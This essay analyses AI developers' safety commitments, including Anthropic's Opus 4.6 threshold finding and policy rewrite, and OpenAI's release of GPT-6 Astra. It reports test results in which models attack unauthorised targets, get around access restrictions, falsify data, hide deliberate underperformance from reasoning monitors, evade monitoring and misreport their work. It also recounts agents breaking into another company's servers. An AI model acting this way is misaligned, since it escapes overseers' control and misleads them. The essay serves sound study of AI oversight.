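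That defence doesn't extend to the Risk Report, where Anthropic used the same survey to support a larger claim, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. That claim needed stronger evidence than a survey that couldn't distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. Anthropic had some, and sent it to METR in correspondence, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used the model. METR says this material was a meaningful further reason to think the risk was lower, though not enough without outside evidence. The Risk Report would have been more convincing if it had included more of it.

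### Who checked the finding

Before the release, one team at Anthropic reported on the model's abilities and another criticised the report. The company consulted outside experts on the results, and then its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Internal criticism is useful, but both teams and both executives worked for the company that was about to launch the model.

According to the system card, staff were also working under time pressure and used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. Anthropic recognised that a model with bad intentions could exploit this to influence its own assessment. It had found no sign of such intentions in Opus 4.6 and so considered the risk small, but it expected the problem to grow.

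METR began its official review of the automated research section on 6 March, about a month after the launch, and published it on 8 May, too late to affect the decision to release. METR did find a mistake that no ordinary reader could have found, since nothing in the system card indicates that one of the five had failed to answer. METR learned of this only because Anthropic told it.

Anthropic deserves credit for that, and for making most of the other criticisms possible. It published the original answers when it could have published only the final count, and it gave METR the survey questions and an unredacted copy of the sabotage report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally presented its evidence in that report clearly. A developer that disclosed less would have attracted less criticism, which matters when comparing Anthropic with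 companies whose surveys nobody has seen.

### Whether the finding was true, and whether an error would have come to light

The finding was probably true. Many companies would like a model that can do a junior researcher's whole job, and if Opus 4.6 could, some of them would surely have noticed and said so after months of use. Months of harmless use would be weaker evidence about whether a model could help with a rare attack. Nobody had the evidence from those months in February, though, so it can't show that Anthropic's confidence was justified at the time.

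Anthropic could easily have reached the same finding about a model that had only just crossed the threshold. Most of the automated tests were already saturated, so that model's scores on them would have been no more informative than those of Opus 4.6. In the staff survey, perhaps eight people would have given high answers instead of five. Anthropic would presumably have contacted all eight, and some would have changed their minds. But it had set no standard in advance for how many of the others had to hold firm before it accepted that the model had crossed. The survey would probably have revealed a model far over the threshold, because staff would have seen it doing their colleagues' work.

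The sabotage report offered some protection against that kind of error because Anthropic had promised to write it whatever the survey found. Anthropic explains in its log of policy changes that ruling out the threshold had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like", and that it did not want to rely on them alone. In the report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". If the staff were wrong about the threshold, the company had still written the kind of case its policy would have required, though slightly late.

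The imagined developer could do the same by promising in 2024 to add its safeguards to any model that scores close to the pathogen threshold, on either side of it. Its staff could then keep arguing about what the questions measure without the launch depending on who wins. Filters and access limits would cost more than writing a report and would inconvenience legitimate users, but the developer would no longer have to trust a judgment its own staff made five weeks before a launch.

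## Applying the tests: OpenAI's release of a model it rated Critical for cyber capability

A developer that adds safeguards without arguing about the threshold still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI faced that decision in late summer 2026, when it concluded that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had crossed the Critical threshold, the highest in its safety policy for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also concluded that its safeguards made the model safe enough to release. It released Astra on 3 September. By the end of the month, it had decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and in mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

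### What a Critical rating required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber capability. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit existing kinds of attack. It is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

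In its strictest rule, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard". But it gave examples of safeguards only for High models and left the Critical standard for later. It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

For release, OpenAI required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It didn't say how small the remaining risk had to be. The original version, from December 2023, was a little more definite. It allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version dropped that rating. Neither version banned the release of a Critical model outright, so releasing Astra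 was not necessarily an override. OpenAI kept its commitment if the safeguards were good enough, and the framework left that judgment to OpenAI.

A Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint, recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee decides, and may do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains.

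The Preparedness Framework's wording does not seem to have changed before the release. In a separate document on legal compliance published in May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the Critical rating and linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI therefore did not loosen its rules to fit a model it had already tested. But it had not made the update it had expected to make first, so the framework still contained no Critical standard when OpenAI needed one.

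### A partial halt

The pause that news outlets reported in August combined two responses. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, the company stopped some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that many workloads were still paused and that the company's largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August.

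This was less than a halt to development. OpenAI could reply that the rule didn't yet apply, since it had only failed to rule out a Critical rating, or that it had met the rule by specifying the new controls. Both readings are reasonable, but together they leave the rule with little force. A company that writes the Critical standard itself can end a halt as soon as it has written that standard. Anthropic's February policy was stricter when a model's rating was uncertain, because it required strong evidence that the model was below the threshold.

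OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) requires the safeguards for such a model to stop malicious users from developing serious attacks, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI had described many of its internal controls in August, but outsiders learned these requirements for release in the same post that concluded Astra met them. This is a weak result on the first test, though nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the requirements to suit Astra. They follow fairly closely from the 2025 framework, which also separates malicious users from misbehaving models.

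The Critical rating itself is more convincing. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack, without offering any ideas, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Irregular, an outside security company, saw Astra break into real products but not into any fully hardened target. A company looking for an excuse could have cited Irregular's result and rated the model High. OpenAI instead chose the rating that delayed its launch and increased its costs, which gives the finding more weight. (The interest was not all on one side, since a Critical rating also advertises how capable the model is.)

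### The evidence for release

OpenAI restricted what most customers could do with Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, a limited set of organisations received the model first, and paying subscribers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers initially got the most advanced cyber abilities, and vetted security professionals were to follow. The ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involve writing a working demonstration of a security flaw, while the version for vetted users completed 92%.

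These figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company published on the day of the release. They show how much protection depends on the vetting and on stopping ordinary users from tricking the model. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate systems check the conversation and can block an answer that Astra should have refused to give.

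OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. In one test, it gave models extremely hard security problems and planted a nearby target they had no permission to attack. Sol attacked the planted target in 55% of runs, while Astra never did. In another test, models encountered a warning or an access restriction during simulated office work. Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built the office test after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained Astra to pass that test.

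Several outside organisations tested Astra before its release:

| Tester | What it examined | What it found | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Ability to find and exploit flaws in real products | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34 | Measures ability, not safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whether Astra stays within its task in simulated security tests | It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled this out more explicitly | Astra often suspected a simulation |
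| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, and Sol in 36 of 100 | Three days of testing |
| Four private red-teaming firms | Ways around the safeguards | None serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria | OpenAI set the criteria |

These results came early enough to affect the decision, unlike METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6, but the testers were in a hurry. In up to half of Apollo's samples, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. The UK institute could not complete its tests of how Astra might evade monitoring while working as an agent. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

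The outside organisations only reported what Astra did. The advisory group and OpenAI's leaders decided whether that was safe enough, using an internal report that the company has published only in summary.

### A model that is harder to monitor

The strongest published evidence against release concerned monitoring. Astra usually writes out its reasoning before it acts, and other AI models read that reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning gives these monitors less information than Sol's did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this finding among the seven most important things to know about the launch.

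Astra often writes less reasoning, or none. The UK institute estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the maths problems that take people 31 minutes, while Sol could do so only for problems that take about four minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. It also controls what it writes in its reasoning much better than Sol does. When OpenAI told models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra succeeded in 61% of cases and Sol in 16%, for reasoning of similar length.

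A model with that much control could deliberately do badly on a test and hide it. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge. A monitor that read only the reasoning detected fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Even if such a monitor never raised a false alarm, it would be only about 1.1 times as likely to flag nothing for an honest model as for one hiding its mistakes (1/0.89). OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

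Monitors that also see a model's actions are much better at catching conspicuous attacks. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted target, such a monitor caught every successful attack, even when Astra tried to hide its reasoning. Astra also seems unable to hide the long reasoning that complicated plans require. But when told to commit sabotage secretly, Astra sometimes kept OpenAI's everyday monitoring system from raising its most urgent alarm.

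OpenAI's main answer was that Astra evaded monitors mostly when told to and was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. The company regards the model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. That is a fair answer for customers who use Astra for ordinary work, since a well-behaved model with a weak monitor may be safer than a badly behaved one with a good monitor.

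However, some of the evidence for good behaviour relies on monitoring, so OpenAI can't treat the two kinds of evidence as independent. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's work, and a monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. The company identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. If the monitor caught less than half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, Astra could have behaved no better than Sol and still received only 34 flags. The gap in monitoring is probably not that large in ordinary work, and the test with the planted target doesn't have this problem because an attack is visible in the model's actions.

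The 2025 framework already covered part of this problem. If a High or Critical model could undermine its safeguards, OpenAI had to show that the safeguards would hold up against the "capability and/or propensity" it had discovered. OpenAI's answer addresses what Astra tends to do (propensity) more than what it can do (capability), which the words "and/or" arguably allow. Yet one test also found some propensity. When Astra learned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote less and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks, even though nobody had told Astra to evade the monitor.

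Deliberate underperformance is a bigger concern where Astra's scores were reassuringly low than for its cyber rating, which was already at the top of the scale. OpenAI rated the model below Critical in biology and below High in the ability to improve AI systems. The framework required either tests that overcome deliberate underperformance or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. In some of the biology tests, OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which accounts for refusals but not for wrong answers a model might give on purpose.

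OpenAI also promised not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not state the limit. A figure, such as the share of sabotage attempts that its monitors must catch, would let outsiders check the promise when the next model arrives.

### What the refusal of GPT-6.1 shows

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In a statement to CNN, carried in Egypt Independent's *‘Didn’t quite meet the bar’* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less lazy but fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what work it had done. The reduced laziness and the failure to stay within authorisation may be related, since a model that tries harder to finish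 a task has more chances to exceed its instructions.

Both grounds have a basis in the 2025 framework. OpenAI listed consistently following users' instructions among its examples of how to show that a High model is well behaved, and counted escaping a container or lying to a user as evidence against this. But it called the examples illustrative and did not say how often a model would have to misbehave to fail. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had a private pass mark or its staff looked at the results and judged them too poor. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined its terms, and called for independent oversight of such decisions.

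On the day of the news report, OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for documenting that a training run is safe, and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. So OpenAI was still writing down some of its safety practices while making decisions of this kind.

The refusal is good evidence that OpenAI's process can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that the process is reliable. Even the pressured staff in the earlier worked example rejected 40% of unsafe models, so one refusal of an unsafe model is about what one would expect from a rather poor process.

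OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a company interested only in sales might have made the same choice. OpenAI also gave up less by refusing than it would have a month earlier, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. And the refusal came in a month when Anthropic's chief executive had proposed slowing frontier AI development and OpenAI's had agreed to more safeguards. These reasons don't make the decision less right, but holding this model back tested OpenAI's restraint less than holding back GPT-6 Astra would have.

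Outsiders could have learned more from the decision if OpenAI had published GPT-6.1's scores with it. They know that GPT-6 Astra passed while getting around warnings in 19% of runs of the office test. If they learned that GPT-6.1 had failed with, say, 30%, they would know roughly where the threshold for passing was. The scores would be of little help to attackers, who could not use an unreleased model anyway.

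### An improved model or a lower bar

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news of the refusal. Three explanations would fit that sequence, and each predicts different results:

| Explanation | On the tests GPT-6.1 failed | On new tests of the same behaviour | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI improved the model | GPT-6.2 does better | GPT-6.2 does better | Unchanged |
| OpenAI trained the model to pass those tests | GPT-6.2 does better | Little or no improvement | Unchanged |
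| OpenAI relaxed the bar | Little or no improvement | Little or no improvement | Lower |

A good score for GPT-6.2 would not be enough to tell these explanations apart, because outsiders don't have GPT-6.1's scores or the pass mark to compare it with. They also need results from new tests, because seven weeks is long enough either to fix a real fault or to train the model to pass a few known tests. Barez warned that training a model to do better where testers found a problem may leave the cause in place, and asked for evidence that the improvement holds beyond the tests that revealed it.

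OpenAI may also have strengthened the safeguards around GPT-6.2 rather than changing the model's behavior. That would be a legitimate reason to release it, provided the company said so and reported results with and without the safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes sandboxes, alignment tests, monitoring and protections against misuse, stage by stage from research to public release. It therefore explains OpenAI's general approach better than it explains why one version passed and another failed.

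OpenAI already has most of what it needs for a proper comparison. It built some of its tests for GPT-6 Astra after training finished, and when it updated some alignment tests in September, it also reported Astra's results on the new versions. It could do the same for GPT-6.1, even though that model never went on sale. OpenAI's staff presumably know which explanation is right, but they may hesitate to discuss it with outsiders after the dismissal of the three safety researchers. If OpenAI doesn't want to publish the tests, it could let an outside evaluator run both models on the old tests and some new ones, check the pass marks OpenAI used in September and November, and report whether the model improved.

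## Applying the tests: Anthropic's rewriting of its own commitment

Changes to Anthropic's rules are easier to trace than OpenAI's unpublished pass marks, because Anthropic keeps old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online with a log of changes. On 24 February 2026, about three weeks after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Rewriting a rule lets a developer avoid a pause without overriding the rule or finding that a model falls below a threshold.

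### The edits and their dates

In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever it could not meet the safety standard its next models required. It grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, is for models that could help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons.

Early revisions loosened the details. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It said the old schedule had led to rushed work, and admitted missing the last deadline by three days. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built a model that needed the level below, because it now thought the promise added needless complexity.

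Four later edits bear more directly on what the company had bound itself to do:

| Version | Main change | Anthropic's reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (14 May 2025) | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that run its models | Jailbreaks are likelier than theft to give many people dangerous help | Eight days before Claude Opus 4, the first model released under ASL-3 |
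| 3.0 (24 February 2026) | Drops the commitment to pause unilaterally | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers in front | About three weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | Defines the AI research threshold as a doubling in the pace of AI progress | Readers had found the wording ambiguous | Five days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview |
| 3.3 (26 May 2026) | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | The new wording better tracks the threat | Seven weeks before the cut-off for models in the August Risk Report |

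The May 2025 edit has the most suspicious timing. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people whom ASL-3 security must stop. In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded any employee who has, or can request, access to systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model, while a single jailbreak could open it to many users. That is plausible, but a thief could also publish the weights, letting anyone run the model without filters.

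Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, wrote that some people at Anthropic believed ASL-3 was meant to stop such employees, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time available. He was describing confusion about the standard and did not say this was why the company edited it. But a company that can't meet a target a week before a launch has a motive to lower it, however small the threat. Anthropic's argument would have been more convincing if made months earlier.

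The April 2026 edit is easier to defend. Version 3.0 had set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. By that measure, Opus 4.6 might already have crossed it, since the median estimate among staff surveyed in February was a 100% productivity gain. The edit ruled out that reading. But Anthropic had defined a similar threshold in 2025 by how fast the effective computing power behind the best models was growing, which measures the pace of progress, so it had good grounds for calling the edit a clarification.

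Anthropic gives a single phrase in its log as the reason for the May 2026 edit. It also published a marked-up copy of the policy, so readers can compare the wording, but they have no argument to assess.

### What version 3.0 took out

Under version 2.2, if a model required ASL-3 and Anthropic could not meet it, Anthropic had to use equally strong temporary measures. If those failed, it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights. It also had to pause training on any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

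In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but strong protection against theft by states, which the old policy would have required at higher thresholds, is now only a recommendation. That same month, Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Version 3.0 removes that threshold, along with the duty to write a safety case for any model that crossed it.

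Anthropic retained a promise to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, say that Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals did not match it, and now starts from a lower standard that it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

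### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He argues that a rigid commitment helps only if the people who wrote it predicted the future well. If they didn't, it can bind a company to something useless or harmful. The old policy seemed to require security good enough to stop state-backed thieves once models reached the higher thresholds. Anthropic's leaders thought models could plausibly reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have that level of security so soon without pausing, perhaps for years, while less careful companies carried on.

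Karnofsky thinks the policy worked best when it set a demanding target that staff could reach. To meet ASL-3, many teams had to cooperate on filters that resist jailbreaks, and he doubts they would have done so without a public goal. The effect on security was more mixed. Staff worked hard to stop anyone from copying the model weights out of the company, and he worries that they neglected duller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. The ASL-4 goals were so remote that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope the requirement didn't take effect soon.

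Karnofsky's second argument is about honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have done the company enormous damage, because the policy would then have required a pause or a slowdown. He says he felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic reached any unreasonable conclusions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

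The third concerns a grey zone, in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't show that it is high either. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its new model posed little risk of helping novices make weapons. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The people who designed these policies had hoped that a developer would cross a clear threshold and persuade governments to act by raising the alarm. A company that stops in the grey zone can tell governments only that it is unsure the risk is low. Karnofsky expects that such a company would look alarmist and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

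In place of the old commitments, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it can change but tries not to weaken merely because it can't meet them. Karnofsky hopes that fear of embarrassment will be enough to drive the work, and there is some evidence that it can. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in February the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks, by January 2027, at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding, but reported that it had done so by 6 October. But this goal didn't require Anthropic to delay a product, and Anthropic judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

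### How a strict rule can distort the measurement

Karnofsky's second argument applies to any attempt to make a commitment harder to escape, not only Anthropic's. If the imagined developer's policy allowed no override of the pathogen threshold, its staff could still argue that the model had never crossed it. This kind of rationalization is harder to see than one for an override, because measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold always involves technical choices.

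Stricter consequences can therefore achieve less than they promise. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 models really have crossed a threshold. Under a rule that requires extra safeguards, the staff recognise 80 of them, and the safeguards prevent half the expected harm from each. A pause would prevent all of it, but because so much more now depends on the answer, the staff recognise only 40. Both rules prevent the same total harm:

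extra safeguards: 80 × 0.5 = 40

pause: 40 × 1 = 40

The harsher rule is better only if it gains more in protection than it loses in detection.

This argument doesn't necessarily favour softer consequences. The staff miss more models under the harsher rule because they would have to live with the result. If an outside team measured the models, the developer could keep the pause and might still catch nearly as many. Anthropic said in version 3.0 that no well-established organisations or procedures existed for outside review of its Risk Reports, which made outside measurement harder in practice. But that is a reason to build such organisations, and Williams and Freund point out that a commitment to work with them would have encouraged people to build them.

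It is also unclear how much consequences distort measurement. Karnofsky's evidence is his own experience. It deserves some weight, since few companies like to admit that their safety assessments are under pressure, but it also supports the change he wanted. The finding on Opus 4.6 complicates his account. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have had few consequences for Anthropic, yet the company still relied on a flawed staff survey, so poor methods can produce a convenient result even when little is at stake.

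### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Many critics object less to the new policy than to what Anthropic's staff had said about the old one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects several examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When somebody complained that the first version was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance.

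Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, and that he never claimed they would not move. Another employee, Drake Thomas, thinks version 3.0 is an improvement, but conceded that the first version and many staff statements had presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault.

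Karnofsky says he saw these policies as a way to make companies work harder on safety and to try out rules that governments might later adopt, and that he never regarded a long voluntary pause as a main purpose. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky has been consistent about this. But Karnofsky's 2024 description of if-then commitments included delaying development or deployment if necessary, and also suggested that companies add escape clauses. A reader could still reasonably have expected a company with such a policy to stop in some circumstances.

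A second complaint is that Anthropic removed the "if-then" itself, the promise that crossing a threshold without the safeguards would stop the work. Readers who knew the company would revise its policy could expect it to move a threshold or replace a safeguard, but many did not expect it to abandon that promise. Karnofsky replies that he always thought of the first version as a draft and that new kinds of project often change beyond recognition. He is also surprised by how few specific examples he has seen of people who relied on a promise. But some critics say the policy influenced decisions about whether to work at Anthropic, and Thomas agrees that it played some part in recruitment.

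The critics also point out that Anthropic earns more if it can keep releasing models, and that its staff hold shares whose value depends on that. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. These interests don't make his arguments wrong, but they mean we can't rely on his sincerity to judge whether the arguments are right.

### An escape clause that Anthropic did not use

On the first test, Anthropic had stated part of its main reason in advance. Under METR's 2023 description of these policies, a developer could cite competition if it admitted its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's clause was narrower. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless and clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let it do so if any competitor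 had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

That condition had not been met in February 2026. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes a world in which careful developers pause while careless ones carry on, and says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The company replaced the rule before it needed to invoke the escape clause, so it never had to make the admission.

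Karnofsky thinks that waiting and then invoking the clause in the grey zone would have alarmed nobody and would have taught other developers that they could drop a promise once it became inconvenient. Revising the policy early, on principle, seemed more honest to him. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke its promises, but he agrees that announcing the change early was better than abandoning the commitment on the day it came due.

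The timing also counts against the idea that Anthropic made up its reasons to suit Opus 4.6, because the case for version 3.0 was much older than that model's test results. Karnofsky had pushed for the change since February 2025. Thomas says that staff had wide access to early discussion of it from January 2025, and to a near-final draft for at least three months before publication.

Anthropic had not listed Karnofsky's other two reasons, the pressure on assessments and the width of the grey zone, as grounds for loosening the policy. He says he learned about both by working with the policy. Under the rule proposed earlier for unforeseen reasons, the company could have considered them, but should have sent them to an outside reviewer first.

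### Old news and new evidence

The second test is how strong the new evidence was. Karnofsky acknowledges that one of the reasons, the poor prospects for regulation, was not a recent discovery and did not prompt the revision. That reason could still be a good one, and a large company may take a year to act on it, but it can't support a claim that the facts had recently changed.

The experience with ASL-3 was new, but it supports less than it may seem to. Failing to find compelling evidence of high risk after nine months is good evidence that the risk is hard to measure, but weak evidence that it is low, because a dangerous model could produce the same inconclusive results. Anthropic recognised this in 2025, when it treated its doubt as a reason to add safeguards. In 2026, Karnofsky treated a similar doubt as a reason not to be bound to pause. He can consistently hold both views, since filters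 are far less disruptive than a pause and work whether or not anyone else is convinced. Still, he would presumably also have thought a pause unnecessary if the trial had shown the risk to be low. Only a clear finding of danger would have strengthened the case for keeping the commitment, so most of the likely results favoured dropping it.

Karnofsky's argument also depends on how rivals would respond to a pause, and outsiders can't check much of what he says about that. He is confident that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, but he declined to name them. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but add that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve it, the company should campaign harder for regulation than it had by then.

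### Review after the fact

Anthropic does worst on the third test. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had promised to seek outside advice on its assessments of models and safeguards, but not on changes to the policy. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved version 3.0 only "very recently" before publication. Karnofsky also received comments on early copies, but they were private, so the public can't tell from them whether anyone without a stake agreed.

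The new policy took effect on the day Anthropic published it, so outsiders could respond only once it was in force. Two months' notice would have done the company little harm, because by its own account the situation it feared had not arrived. Anthropic could have applied the delay only to changes that loosen the policy, and published an outside assessment before the board voted.

Later independent assessments were more favorable to the decision than to how Anthropic had described its commitments. Williams and Freund's first reaction was negative, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the new policy. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought that keeping the commitment and relying on the escape clause would have tempted it to understate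 how much risk it was adding. They valued the Risk Reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company. On balance, they preferred honesty about these limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

Even Habryka considered the old policy unworkable given what Anthropic is trying to do, though he would rather the company stopped building more powerful models and campaigned for a pause. So people without a stake in Anthropic could reach much of the same conclusion, which is some evidence that the change of mind was warranted. They agreed less about what Anthropic owed people who had trusted the old policy. Williams and Freund think it can rebuild trust by following through on the new policy, while Mowshowitz thinks it should stop calling its intentions commitments.

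### When the threshold arrived

In November 2026, Anthropic reached the kind of threshold that had worried Karnofsky. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said it had met its AI research threshold in an amended prospectus, filed on 10 November ahead of its stock market listing. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The old policy also counted projected progress, though it measured progress differently, and would have required at least enough security to stop state-backed thieves. So a commitment that Anthropic dropped in February might well have come due within nine months.

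Karnofsky could take the finding as support for his claim that a softer policy would make it easier to declare a threshold met before there was direct proof. The company had less to lose, and it did so. But the prospectus doesn't isolate the effect of the softer policy, because a company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose such risks, and investors may not regard faster research as bad news. The company's earlier reporting also wasn't especially clear, despite the softer consequences. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was true, but it didn't show how close the factor was to the threshold of 2.

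Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Anthropic had stopped promising to pause, but Version 3.1 stated explicitly that it remained free to do so when it saw fit, and Karnofsky had said that a unilateral pause might one day be right. The old policy also covered pausing training, which is a bigger step than pausing general release. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants to slow it down.

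Mowshowitz had written in advance that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important sacrifice to itself, he would have been wrong about the company and would say so in public. Outsiders can therefore look at how long the pause lasts and how much Anthropic gives up. Anthropic has more control over both than it would have had under the old policy, which would have required it to put specified safeguards in place before going ahead. It can now end the pause whenever it judges that safety has caught up.
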